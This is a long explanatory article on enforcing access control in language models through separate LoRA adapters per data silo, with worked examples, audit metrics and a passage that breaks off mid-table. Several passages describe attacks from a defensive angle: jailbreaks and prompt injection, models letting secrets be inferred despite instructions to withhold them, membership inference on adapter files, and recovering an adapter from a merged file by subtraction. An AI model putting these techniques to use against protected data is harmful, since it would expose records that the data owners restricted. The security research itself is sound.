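# Answering questions across restricted data silos with separately trained models

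## The problem of answering across restricted data silos

Organisations rarely let everyone read all their data. A hospital keeps patient records apart from payroll, and a ministry sorts its files by clearance level. A silo is a body of data that requires the same credentials throughout. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "security domain". A user's permission set is the set of silos they may consult. Administrators have enforced such permissions on files and databases for decades. But training a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, on a silo mixes the silo's contents into the model's numerical parameters, where file permissions no longer apply to them.

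One response is to train a separate model, or a small add-on to a shared model, on each silo. When a user logs in, the system combines only those for the silos the user may see. The combination should answer questions that need several silos and contain nothing from silos the user may not see.

### A running example

Suppose a company has three silos with these records in them.

| Silo | Contents | Records |
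|---|---|---|
| A | Staff travel | Ruiz visited Norvik in January; Hale visited Delmar in March; Okafor visited Delmar in June |
| B | Supplier contracts | Norvik's contract ends on 31 March; Delmar's ends on 30 September |
| C | Internal audit | Auditors suspect Norvik of false invoicing |

A manager who may read A and B, but not C, asks which employees visited a supplier whose contract ends in March. The answer is Ruiz, but it can't be found in either silo alone, because the travel records don't include contract dates and the contracts don't include travellers' names. This is a cross-silo question, meaning one that can be answered only by combining two or more silos.

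A clerk with both files open could answer such a question in a minute, and a database could answer it with a single query. It becomes hard when the facts are stored in trained models. The obvious alternative is to paste the permitted documents into the model's prompt, but *SecureLLM* (Alabdulkareem, Arnold and colleagues, 2024), a paper from MIT, argues that a system cannot retrieve well from a field whose internal logic the model has never learned.

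### Tokens, logits, fine-tuning and adapters

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To turn logits into probabilities, the program raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. Suppose the model is given the manager's question, and only three tokens have logits high enough to matter: 5 for "Ruiz", 3 for "Hale" and 1 for "Okafor". Their probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2%, so a lead of two points in the logits makes "Ruiz" more than seven times as likely as "Hale". The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete.

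The logits depend on the model's weights, large matrices of numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific body of text. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) writes the fine-tuning objective as the sum, over every token in the new text, of the logarithm of the probability that the model gives that token after everything before it. Training changes the weights to increase this sum. After fine-tuning on silo B, the model should give "March" a high logit after the words "Norvik's contract ends in".

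Ordinary fine-tuning may change every weight. The result is a second model as large as the original, with the silo's influence spread all through it. Hu and colleagues proposed a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, and it happens to suit access control very well. Take one weight matrix W of the shared model, with d rows and k columns. Training leaves W frozen and learns two thin matrices instead, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, where the rank r is a small number such as 8. (These are the usual letters for the matrices and have nothing to do with silos A and B.) The model then uses

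W + BA

wherever it used W before. For an input vector x, the output becomes Wx + BAx: the matrix A squeezes x down to r numbers, B expands them again to full size, and the result is a correction to what the shared model would have computed. In practice a constant multiplies the correction. B starts at zero, so before training the adapted model behaves exactly like the original.

Llama-2-7B, the model in the *SecureLLM* experiments, uses internal vectors of 4,096 numbers, according to the model descriptions in *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025). A square matrix of that size has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, the setting that Alabdulkareem and colleagues chose, B and A together have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 weights, or 256 times fewer. If two such matrices in each of the model's 32 layers are adapted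 this way, the add-on has about 4.2 million weights, compared with 7 billion in the model itself. For GPT-3, a far larger model, Hu and colleagues put the storage for a hundred adapted versions at about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

The base model is the shared model, trained on no silo. A silo's adapter is the set of extra weights trained on that silo. Because the base model stays frozen, everything that training extracted from silo C is in C's adapter. This separation matters more for security than the adapter's size, because an administrator can store, restrict access to or delete the adapter like any other file.

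Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning. LoRA performed equally well on small and medium-sized datasets but learned more slowly once the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. A silo with millions of documents may therefore need a much higher rank than 8.

### Why one model trained on everything cannot be trusted to withhold

The simplest design would be to fine-tune one model on A, B and C together and tell it what each user may know. The manager's session would begin with an instruction not to use or mention audit files. Researchers use this model, called the joint baseline, to benchmark performance. Alabdulkareem and colleagues reject it as a product and call it "not a valid approach" because the restricted knowledge remains in the weights of the model every user queries.

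A model fine-tuned on sensitive records can reproduce them, as Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *TRAP*. Stopping the training early removes much of this memorisation, but they found that it helps least with rare, hard-to-predict strings inside otherwise ordinary text, which is the form sensitive details tend to take. Commercial safeguards do not reliably prevent models from reproducing training text either. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports near-verbatim recovery of entire books, although most of its experiments recovered 10% of a book or less.

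Instructing a model to withhold information is also a weak safeguard, because the instruction is only more text in the prompt. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a language model enforces no boundary between the operator's instructions and any other material in its prompt, and computes a likely next token from all of it. The article is about attackers who hide commands in documents, but the same reasoning applies to a user who types a clever request, because the rule about audit files and the attempt to get around it are both text in the same prompt. David C recommends putting deterministic safeguards around the system, meaning ordinary code that contains no language model.

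*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models obey access rules given in the prompt. Each prompt listed the tables and columns the user could see, and the model had to either translate the user's question into a database query or deny access. On Spider, one of the two question sets, and without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini refused about 71% of the forbidden questions and Llama 3.1 about 58%. A version of DeepSeek-R1 refused 92%, but roughly a quarter of its refusals were for questions the user was entitled to ask. Handing the check to a separate verification step brought every model to between 84% and 88%. Longer and more complicated policies made all the systems less reliable.

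These models are small by present standards, and a current one would probably do better. But a higher percentage still wouldn't be enough, because an audit file that leaks in even 2 out of 100 conversations is not protected. Jayaraman and colleagues write that "access control is absolute", and for that reason they also reject methods whose protection is only probabilistic.

Stronger models can refuse to state a secret and still be influenced by it. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word in the prompt, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and had them write a story. The word never appeared, but a second model that saw two stories and had to match the secret to the right one succeeded up to 79% of the time, against 50% by chance. Telling the writing models to avoid every association with the word mostly pushed the figure below chance, but a reader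 who knows that can reverse the guess. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, similarly found that eight proprietary models refused every direct request for a secret, yet most let it be inferred from their ordinary answers. In both studies the secret was in the prompt rather than in trained weights, so neither measures the joint baseline directly. Still, a model with the audit files in its weights might never mention the investigation and yet advise the manager, without giving a reason, to put off renewing with Norvik.

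The joint baseline also faces an administrative objection. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US agency and partners in several countries, recommends classifying an AI system's output at the same level as its input data instead of building a separate set of guardrails. Applying that rule to training data would put every answer from the joint baseline under the combined restrictions of A, B and C, so the manager could not read any of them, even one about travel alone.

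Some researchers still want to enforce permissions inside one set of weights. Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026), in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, split parts of a model into ordered components and switch some of them off depending on who is asking. They targeted dangerous capabilities in biology, chemistry and computer attacks, not company silos. On questions held back for the final test, the suppression was at most half as large as during the search for settings, and for computer attacks it changed sign. They claim protection only on average, against users who can send queries but cannot touch the weights. They leave worst-case separation as an open problem, but a company with a legal duty to keep C from the manager needs it.

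### Why not a model for every permission set

At the opposite extreme, the company could train a separate model for each combination of silos. The manager would get a model trained only on A and B, which therefore couldn't reveal anything from C. The company could even train that model on questions that combine travel with contracts.

Training a separate model for each permission set scales poorly because every added silo doubles the number of possible sets. N silos allow 2^N sets, or 2^N − 1 without the empty one. Three silos therefore require 7 models, and ten require 1,023, compared with 10 if each silo had its own adapter. Twenty silos require more than a million. Maintenance grows too. With ten silos, each silo belongs to 512 of the 1,023 sets, so revising the supplier contracts would mean retraining 512 models instead of one adapter. In a second paper called *SecureLLM*, from 2025,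 Alabdulkareem, Arnold and colleagues judge the approach impractical for more than four silos.

That threshold seems low. The separate models could themselves be adapters on a shared base, and in the 2024 experiments each adapter took less than an hour to train on one graphics processor. At that rate, training 1,023 adapters would be inconvenient but feasible, though the databases in those experiments were tiny. The formula also counts every possible set of silos, but a company only needs models for the sets its users actually have. A firm with ten silos and a dozen job roles may need only a dozen. Jayaraman and colleagues expect the number of such sets to be far smaller than 2^N, and one of their designs trains an adapter for each.

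So the exponential number of combinations is decisive only where permissions are numerous and irregular. Two other problems remain even when there are few combinations. A user who receives a new combination of permissions must wait for a training run. Training on A and B together also requires practice questions that span them and a person or process with access to both, which may be what the separation was meant to prevent. *FlexOlmo* (2025), a design for data owners who will not pool their data, requires that training work without anyone having joint access to all the data. Each owner trains a module alone, and removing a module removes the influence of its data.

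### The formal goal

Alabdulkareem and colleagues state what a system should achieve with one adapter per silo. Let the silos be S_1 to S_N, and let M_i be the model fine-tuned on silo S_i alone. A user arrives with permission set T, some selection of the N silos. The system forms

M_T = M_i ⊕ M_j ⊕ …

with one term for each silo in T. The symbol ⊕ stands for a composition rule, any procedure that combines several silo models into one output without further training, and M_T is the composed model. It has to meet four conditions:

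1. M_T correctly answers questions about each silo in T.
2. M_T correctly answers questions that need several silos in T together.
3. M_T fails on questions about any silo outside T.
4. The system builds M_T at the moment of use, with no additional training.

For the manager, T contains A and B. The adapter for A was trained on trips and the adapter for B on contract dates. The composed model must connect the two, even though neither adapter was trained on an example that does.

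Most of these conditions are easy to meet individually. The base model satisfies the third because it was not trained on any silo, but it is useless to the manager. The joint baseline satisfies the first but violates the third. The second condition is the hard research problem, because ⊕ has to produce an ability that none of its inputs has. The fourth rules out solving this with a little extra training on A and B together, which would again require a separate model for each combination.

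The word "fails" in the third condition is inexact, because a model with no access to C could still say correctly that the auditors suspect Norvik, either by luck or by inference. *Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models* (Fazlija, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) proves that no mechanism can stop someone from guessing a secret from its correlations with information they may legitimately see, such as a job title that predicts a salary. A more exact requirement is containment, which means an answer depends on no silo outside the permission set. If the company rewrote every file in C, the manager's answers should not change. Composition aims to secure this by never loading C's adapter into the manager's session.

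Containment in this sense also protects more than individual records. Differential privacy, a standard technique that adds noise during training, limits how much any one record can affect the result while letting a model learn general trends. Alabdulkareem and colleagues treat the trends as secret too. The manager has no more right to learn that the auditors have open cases on half the company's suppliers, a fact about C as a whole, than to read the file on Norvik.

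They call the goal compositional security. In cryptography and the theory of secure systems, the term has an older meaning, which concerns whether parts that are secure separately remain secure when connected. Vanagas and colleagues recall from 1980s work on information flow that such parts often do not remain secure. Here the term refers only to the four conditions above, and results about cryptographic protocols do not carry over to them.

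### Leak, confusion and omission

A composed model can go wrong in three ways that call for different remedies.

A leak occurs when information reaches someone who is not entitled to it. Suppose the manager asks the question and receives the answer "Ruiz, who visited Norvik, the supplier under investigation for false invoicing." The name is correct, so a test that checked only names would pass this answer, but the rest comes from silo C, which the manager does not have permission to see. The same answer would be acceptable if the company's chief auditor, who has permission for all three silos, had asked. Nobody can therefore identify a leak without knowing who asked the question.

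In a confusion, content from one permitted silo replaces content from another. The manager receives the answer "Hale." Hale did travel in March, but the question was about the month in which a contract ends, so the answer used the date from the travel records in silo A instead of the date from silo B. No secret has escaped, since the manager may read both silos. The answer is false, but it looks plausible because it is based on a genuine record.

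An omission is an answer that covers one silo's part of the question and drops the rest. For example, the manager receives the answer "Ruiz, Hale and Okafor." All three visited suppliers, but the answer ignores the condition about contracts. An omission can also drop the travel part, as in "Norvik's contract ends in March", which names no employee.

Fazlija and colleagues use a related standard for company assistants, which they call sensitivity awareness. It requires an assistant to withhold sensitive data from unauthorised users, give no inaccurate information, keep to the required output format, and still share what authorised users ask for. A confusion violates the accuracy requirement, and an omission violates the requirement to share. They designed the standard for a single model with access to all the data and a policy to follow, so the same model is responsible for both withholding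 and answering. With separate adapters, these are separate problems. Keeping C's adapter out of the session prevents the leak about the investigation, but it doesn't stop the manager from being told "Hale", because both of the records behind that mistake belong to silos the manager is allowed to read.

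## Keeping unauthorised silos out and auditing the result

With one adapter per silo, a company does most of the work of enforcement before anyone asks a question. The manager, who may read A and B, gets an answer in five steps:

1. A training program takes the frozen base model and the records of one silo and produces that silo's adapter. Jayaraman and colleagues draw each batch of training examples from a single silo and switch off all the other adapters while the batch runs, so no record can alter another silo's weights.
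2. An administrator stores each adapter as a separate file, under the same access restrictions as the silo it came from.
3. When the manager logs in, ordinary authentication software looks up the permission set and attaches it to every question. The manager cannot edit it.
4. The system loads the base model and the adapters for A and B. C's adapter stays on disk.
5. The composition rule combines the loaded adapters, and the program generates an answer.

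Ordinary code checks the credentials and picks the files, so no language model decides who may see what. David C recommends this sort of deterministic safeguard. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes a system called LOCKET that puts the decision inside the model instead. Each request carries a secret token, which a small trained network uses to select an adapter. A request with a wrong or missing token goes to a "defended" adapter, which substantially reduces the personal data an attacker can extract. This is a weaker guarantee than leaving the data out entirely, and a trained network can misroute a request in ways that a lookup table can't.

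Some systems also choose adapters by topic, and they have to apply permissions before choosing. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) used a small statistical model to rank adapters by how well they suited the question, and excluded restricted ones from selection. It treated 21 websites as silos, gave the system the first half of a page and measured perplexity on the second half. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so 1 would be perfect prediction. With Llama-2-7B, perplexity was 2.4 when the system could use every adapter and 15.2 when the right one was off limits. With Mistral-7B, it was 1.9 and 28.2. In the restricted runs, the system used the best remaining adapter, which was trained on a different website, so part of the increase may come from loading the wrong adapter rather than from missing knowledge.

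### Why an adapter that stays on disk cannot matter

Call the base model's weights θ₀ and the three adapters θ_A, θ_B and θ_C. Each adapter is the output of a training run on one silo, so that

θ_C = Train(θ₀, C)

and likewise for the other two. The manager's answer is the output of a program F, which takes the question q, the random numbers r that decide between likely tokens, the base model and the permitted adapters:

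answer = F(q, r, θ₀, θ_A, θ_B)

The audit files affect only θ_C, which is not an input to F. Changing those files therefore cannot change the manager's answer, so containment holds.

The argument holds for every q, including a jailbreak, which is a prompt crafted to get round a model's restrictions. Alabdulkareem and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper that the composed model lacks the parameters for a forbidden silo, so a jailbreak has nothing to release. The argument also doesn't depend on how well F combines the adapters. A system that gives the manager nonsense from A and B is just as secure against leaks from C as one that gives the right name.

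### What the argument assumes

The reasoning is short, and almost all the risk is that one of its premises is false. One premise is that θ₀ contains nothing from any silo. This is plausible for private audit files and a public base model, but hard to check. Jayaraman and colleagues faced this problem with RCV1, a collection of Reuters news articles from 1996 and 1997 that they used as test data. They didn't know whether the makers of their base models had trained on it. The models' initial loss on the articles was high, which suggested to them that the models either had not been trained on the collection or had not retained it.

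A company can also contaminate a clean base model itself, by adding shared training before the silo adapters. In *PermDoRA*, Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) train a common baseline adapter that sits under every silo's own adapter, so any restricted record that gets into the baseline reaches all users. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) deliberately let some restricted text affect the shared part of the model. Their method, GRAM, trains a model from scratch with a removable module for each restricted subject, such as virology. In their main experiment, restricted text always updated its own module and half the time updated the shared core too. Removing the module therefore only approximates a model that never saw the text, and the containment argument doesn't apply.

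Credentials have to be right as well. Jayaraman and colleagues assume that users cannot tamper with theirs, and concede that an attacker who could do so would gain access to any silo. Alabdulkareem and colleagues see this reliance on credentials as the design's attraction, because it reduces the security of the language model to the security of the company's existing login system. That is a gain, since companies know how to run login systems, but those systems fail in familiar ways. If nobody removes the manager from the audit group after a temporary assignment, the manager keeps access to silo C. Misfiled records do similar harm. If a travel memo in silo A mentions the auditors' suspicions about Norvik, training puts those suspicions into A's adapter, where users with access to A can learn them even though the proof about C remains valid.

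The adapter files need as much protection as the records. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone who has an adapter and its base model can often tell whether a given record was in the training data, even though the adapter is only a few million numbers with no readable text. The simplest version of this test, called a membership inference attack, measures the model's loss on the record, which is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gives to the tokens. Training lowers the loss on the records it uses, so a low loss suggests that the record was among them. Ran and colleagues strengthened the attack by comparing the adapted model with the base model. The base model is usually public, and the adapter's documentation normally names it.

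They scored the attacks by AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a randomly chosen training record as more likely to be training data than a randomly chosen record from outside the training set. Guessing gives 0.5. Against Llama-2 with adapters for three datasets, the attacks reached 0.721, 0.765 and 0.775, although the adapters were trained cautiously enough to avoid overfitting. An attacker with C's adapter file could apply the same method to the sentence "Auditors suspect Norvik of false invoicing" and to a version that names Delmar instead.

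Adapter files may also reveal a silo's general subject. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) reports that the subject area of an adapter's training data could be identified from the adapted model's replies to a fixed set of neutral prompts. The study used 36 training runs on one small model, and attempts to identify the subject directly from the weights were not distinguishable from chance under its stricter statistical analysis.

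To save time, a system may add A's and B's adapters into the base weights once and keep the merged file for everyone with that permission set. If the manager later loses access to B, withdrawing B's adapter is not enough, because the merged file, which is easy to forget, still contains it. *PHLoRA* (2025) extracts an adapter without training data by subtracting the base weights from the fine-tuned weights, then using a standard matrix factorisation to write the difference as two thin matrices. By the same arithmetic, if the merge was a plain sum, someone who holds the merged file, the base model and A's adapter can subtract the last two from the first to recover B's adapter.

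Deleting records from a silo poses the same difficulty. Fleshman and colleagues count efficient deletion among the main benefits of separate adapters. The company removes the document and retrains only the adapter that learned from it, which takes up to 80 times less compute than fine-tuning again on everything. In their test with Llama-2-7B, perplexity on the deleted documents rose from 1.8 to 11.9. But the deletion is complete only if the company also finds and rebuilds every merged copy that includes the old adapter.

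### How containment differs from differential privacy

The limit that differential privacy puts on the influence of any one record has an exact form. Take two datasets D and D′ that are identical except for one record, and a randomised training procedure M. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set E of possible results,

Pr[M(D) in E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in E] + δ

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, adding or removing one audit file can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e, about 2.7.

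The bound weakens quickly for groups of records, which is how a model can still reveal general trends. Ten records together can change a probability by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, and a whole silo has far more than ten records. Containment requires the probabilities to be exactly equal for any two versions of silo C, however different. In the notation above, ε and δ are both zero and the protected unit is the whole silo. An adapter for C trained to this standard would learn nothing from C and be useless to the auditors. A system can meet the standard for the manager only because it decides for each user whether to load the adapter.

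The two protections can work together. Containment does nothing once a thief has C's adapter, but differential privacy would still limit what the file reveals about any one supplier. However, Ran and colleagues tested several defences and found that differential privacy did not reduce the risk while keeping the model useful. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, did both, as did leaving certain layers out of the fine-tuning.

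### An audit for permissioned models

Even when a design has been proved correct, a company may build it incorrectly, for example by entering the wrong file name in the table that links silos to adapters. Jayaraman and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) therefore provide a formal definition of correct enforcement and a way to audit a running system from outside.

Under this definition, access control is correct when every response to every user is "relevant". A response is relevant if the model generated it with the parameters that the user's permitted silos affect, along with any parameters that belong to no silo. A silo affects a set of parameters if training used the silo's data to change them. The proof is that training sends each silo's records to that silo's adapter and the system activates the adapters in the user's permission set, so each response comes from permitted parameters.

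"Relevant" is an odd word here because it describes how the system produced the answer rather than the answer's content. A confusion such as "Hale" is still relevant.

An outside auditor can't see which parameters produced an answer, so Jayaraman and colleagues add a quantity they call access advantage. It depends on a relevance score between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of questions the model answers correctly. For a user u with permission set S_u and another user v whose set S_v shares no silo with it, the system achieves an access advantage of α if

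average over questions q about S_u of [score for u ⊖ score for v] ≥ α

where ⊖ is some measure of difference, in the simplest case subtraction.

In the audit game, the auditor logs in as a user who may read only the contracts and asks when Norvik's contract ends, then asks the same question as a user who may read only travel records. The system passes if, over many such questions, the first user's answers are better than the second's by at least α. The two users' permission sets must not overlap. If both could read the contracts, both would get correct answers, and even a perfect system would show no difference. The auditor may pose as any user but otherwise asks questions as an honest user would.

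### The two measures, with worked examples

The Utility Gap Index, or UGI, uses the quality of the answers as the score. For each ordered pair of silos, the auditor takes questions about one silo, measures quality with that silo's adapter active and again with the other's, and records the absolute difference. UGI is the average over all pairs. Suppose the company tests A and B:

| Questions about | Correct with A's adapter | Correct with B's adapter | Gap |
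|---|---|---|---|
| A (travel) | 55% | 5% | 0.50 |
| B (contracts) | 15% | 45% | 0.30 |

UGI is (0.50 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.40.

The Domain Distinguishability Index (DDI) uses membership inference as an audit. The auditor activates A's adapter, takes some of A's training records as members and some of B's as non-members, and checks whether an attack can tell them apart. Suppose the losses are 0.4, 0.9 and 1.6 on three of A's travel records and 1.2, 2.1 and 2.5 on three of B's contracts. The travel record has the lower loss in eight of the nine possible travel-contract pairs (the exception is 1.6 against 1.2), so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. The auditor then activates B's adapter and reverses the roles. If that gives an AUC of 1, DDI is the average of the two, 0.94.

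Jayaraman and colleagues compute DDI with five attacks. One uses the loss alone, as in the example. Another, the reference attack, subtracts the base model's loss on the same text, which removes the effect of some texts being easier to predict than others. They also report how many members an attack identifies when it is limited to mislabelling 1% of non-members as members.

### Results with one silo at a time

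A separate rank-64 adapter was trained for every silo in five public datasets, with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B as base models. WMDP has multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. GPQA has graduate-level science questions, SimpleQA has short factual questions on ten subjects, and PubMedQA has questions on medical articles. The DDI columns give the average AUC with one silo active.

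| Dataset | Silos | Training records | DDI, loss attack (Llama / Mistral) | DDI, reference attack (Llama / Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 3 | 2,936 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 1.00 |
| GPQA | 3 | 360 | 0.97 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 4,089 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.98 |
| RCV1 | 4 | 45,622 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| PubMedQA | 10 | 200,000 | 0.81 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

UGI was much lower and varied more. It was highest on SimpleQA, at about 0.50 when only word-for-word correct answers counted. The paper suggests that under this strict scoring, any score above 0.2 is enough to conclude that access control works.

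The UGI of 0.50 on SimpleQA must come from questions the adapters had already seen. UGI is the gap between two accuracies, so it can't exceed the larger one, and with Llama the adapters answered 55% of their training questions word for word but only 2% of the held-out ones. Training questions are adequate for an audit, which only needs to check whether the right adapter is active, but the score is little evidence of how useful the system would be for new questions. The joint baseline, one adapter trained on all ten subjects, got 17% of the held-out questions right. Jayaraman and colleagues attribute the separate adapters' lower accuracy to each one receiving only a small share of an already small dataset. On the larger RCV1, the joint adapter scored 17% and the separate ones 18%.

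The authors created ten silos for PubMedQA, which had no natural ones, by clustering similar articles. An adapter trained on one cluster answered questions about another almost as well as the right adapter did, so UGI was close to zero. Yet the reference attack identified the active silo almost perfectly. With Llama, it detected 98% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 16% for the plain loss attack. Training had left traces of particular articles in the adapters without making the answers noticeably better. The authors conclude that DDI is the better measure of enforcement.

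They also checked that a bad system would score badly on these measures. They trained a single adapter on all the silos and put an instruction such as "use domain 1" in front of each question. UGI was near zero and DDI averaged between 0.50 and 0.59, close to chance. The instructions differed by only a token or two, and the researchers acknowledge that better wording might have had more effect.

### Limits of the two measures

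Both measures compare a model's behaviour under different adapters, so they can show that switching adapters has an effect. UGI can't show whether each group gets the right adapter. Suppose a technician swaps the two adapters in the worked example, so that people with travel permissions get the contracts adapter and vice versa. Each gap changes sign but keeps its size, and because UGI uses absolute values, it is still 0.40. An auditor who looked at the accuracies themselves would notice the swap at once. DDI would drop towards 0, since members would now have the higher losses.

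In DDI, members and non-members come from different silos, so they differ by design, and anyone can tell a travel record from a contract without using the model. Membership inference research has the same problem. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) shows that members and non-members in common test sets differ so much in date or style that one can separate them without using the model. *FiMMIA* (2025) reports severe differences of this kind in most of the recent benchmarks it examined. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that nobody can evaluate a membership inference attack without a fair sample of non-members.

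Part of this objection fails because DDI averages over both orders of each pair. If travel records were easier to predict than contracts regardless of which adapter was active, an AUC of 0.9 in one order would become 0.1 in the other, and the average would be 0.5. This seems to have happened in the test with written instructions. On SimpleQA, one attack against Llama averaged 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.43, so many individual pairs must have been near 0 or 1.

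Averaging can't remove the effect of learning a subject. A's adapter makes all travel records more predictable, including ones it never saw, and that alone can push DDI towards 1. To test whether the adapter reveals particular records, the auditor would need to use unseen travel records as the non-members. The attacks by Ran and colleagues, who did divide their data fairly, reached 0.775 at best, well below most of the DDI figures. Their training settings also differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a DDI near 1 may largely reflect subject matter.

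A more serious security problem is that a high score doesn't rule out a breach. Suppose a programming error added C's adapter to the manager's session at a tenth of its normal strength. Switching between permitted and forbidden silos would still change the answers a lot, so UGI and DDI could both remain high while some information from the audit files reached the manager. Jayaraman and colleagues acknowledge that DDI is only as good as the best available membership attack. An attacker may also do things the audit game leaves out, such as asking the same forbidden question in a thousand ways.

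Roland and colleagues use a harsher test. After removing a module, they fine-tune the model on a small sample of the removed subject (512 sequences, or about half a million tokens) and measure how much ability returns. If the knowledge were only suppressed, a little training should bring it back quickly. Their models regained about as much ability as models that had never seen the data. A silo adapter that was never loaded leaves nothing to bring back, but a company could use the same test to check for silo data in its base model or in a shared baseline adapter.

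An auditor shouldn't expect a model to fail completely on a forbidden subject. In their experiment with children's stories, a model that had never seen one story topic predicted stories on it as well as an ordinary model did 65% of the way through training. With GRAM, the figure was 61%. Both figures are this high because most of what helps a model predict one kind of story is common to all of them.

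### Whether a high DDI is good or bad

Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues borrowed both measures but interpreted DDI in the opposite way. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on three SimpleQA subjects and found an average DDI of 0.65. Because this is above 0.5, they take it as evidence that separate adapters don't guarantee privacy. Jayaraman and colleagues treat a higher DDI as better, so by their standard 0.65 would be too low.

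Their UGI isn't comparable with the earlier one either, because they define it as the gain from adding a silo's adapter to the shared baseline, with no second silo involved. Accuracy rose from 0.7% to 12.4%, a gain of about 0.12, although elsewhere in the paper the gain on SimpleQA is only 0.011. DDI also varies widely around its average, with history at 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.26. Their main experiment, on merging adapters, belongs with the composition rules.

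The two readings answer different questions, and a third question matters more to the manager's employer than either:

| Question | Active adapter | Texts to compare | Desired AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does activating A's adapter change the model? | A | A's training records and B's | Near 1 |
| Can someone using A's adapter tell which records trained it? | A | A's training records and similar unseen ones | Near 0.5 |
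| Does anything from A reach a user without permission? | Any except A | A's training records and similar unseen ones | 0.5 |

Jayaraman and colleagues use DDI to test whether activating an adapter changes the model, so a high score is a good result here. A low score doesn't necessarily mean there is a leak, since an adapter that had learned nothing would score 0.5 and leak nothing.

The privacy reading applies when people can use a silo's model but not see its records, such as researchers who consult a model of patient files, or a thief with a stolen adapter. A high AUC is a bad result in these cases. For an employee who may open every file in A, it hardly matters if the model reveals that a certain trip is in the travel records. DDI as published is also a poor test of this kind of privacy, since its non-members come from another silo.

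Neither paper reports the third comparison, the one that bears on containment. Even there, an AUC of 0.5 would show only that a particular attack had failed. A company can test containment more directly by replacing C's adapter with one trained on invented audit files, fixing the random numbers, and asking the system the same questions under the manager's login. If the software and hardware are otherwise deterministic, the answers should be identical before and after the swap, and any difference means that something from C is affecting them.

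## Why one confident silo tends to decide each word

With C's adapter left on disk, the manager's answer can depend only on the base model and the adapters for A and B, but the system still has to combine the two models' outputs into one answer. At each step, the base model assigns a logit to every possible next token, once with A's adapter and once with B's, and the two sets of logits usually differ.

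Alabdulkareem and colleagues write that, most of the time, "every silo but one is irrelevant and confused", while the remaining silo is likely to produce a confident prediction. If so, the system can follow the strongest prediction at each token. Their 2024 paper offers this observation as the motivation for the design and doesn't test it separately.

Their task was to translate English questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Suppose the manager asks who visited, in June, a supplier whose contract ends in September. The answer is Okafor, and the query needs this condition:

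`contract_end = 'September' AND visit_month = 'June'`

The column `contract_end` exists only in silo B and `visit_month` only in silo A, so B's model should be the confident one at the start and A's after the word AND. Either model can supply AND, because it is part of SQL. Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute*, among models specialised in mathematics, coding and following instructions. All the models predicted punctuation and function words similarly, so those tokens gave little guidance on which model to use. The researchers therefore trained model selection only on tokens where the models disagreed.

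### The idealised case

Alabdulkareem and colleagues describe an ideal setting in which following the strongest prediction is the best policy. Each silo has its own alphabet, with no symbols in common with the others. A state machine describes each silo's contents by listing, for each state, the symbols that may come next and the state each one leads to. A machine for the travel records might allow the column name `traveller` first and then only employees' names. The correct output is a string that the union of the machines accepts.

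Suppose each model gives a high logit h to the symbols its machine allows next and a lower logit l to all others, including every symbol from other silos. Each symbol belongs to one silo, so only that silo's model can give it h. Taking the maximum across models therefore gives h to exactly the symbols that some machine allows next, and l to the rest.

Adding the logits works equally well in this setting. With N models, an allowed symbol gets h + (N − 1)l and a forbidden one gets Nl, so the lead is still h − l. Averaging also ranks the symbols correctly but divides the lead by N. With ten silos, a lead of 6 points shrinks to 0.6, and the probability of the right token in a choice between two falls from 99.8% to 65%.

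In the textbook sense, a union of machines accepts a string only if one machine accepts all of it. With separate alphabets, that string would come entirely from one silo, which rules out the manager's query. Alabdulkareem and colleagues must mean something looser, with the machines taking turns, since they write that the best output depends on "one silo at a time". But cross-silo questions need a rule for when a turn ends, and the ideal doesn't provide one. A query with only the contract condition is also a legitimate string, even though it ignores half the question.

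They regard SQL as close to the ideal because a query consists mostly of names from particular silos in a structure they all share. Other tasks fit the ideal less closely, especially when an answer requires reasoning across silos rather than combining parts that each come wholly from one silo.

### A three-token example

Suppose the program has already written `contract_end = 'September' AND`. The next token should be `visit_month`. Only three tokens matter, and for simplicity each column name is a single token:

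| | `visit_month` | `contract_end` | AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits from A's model | 6 | 0 | 2 |
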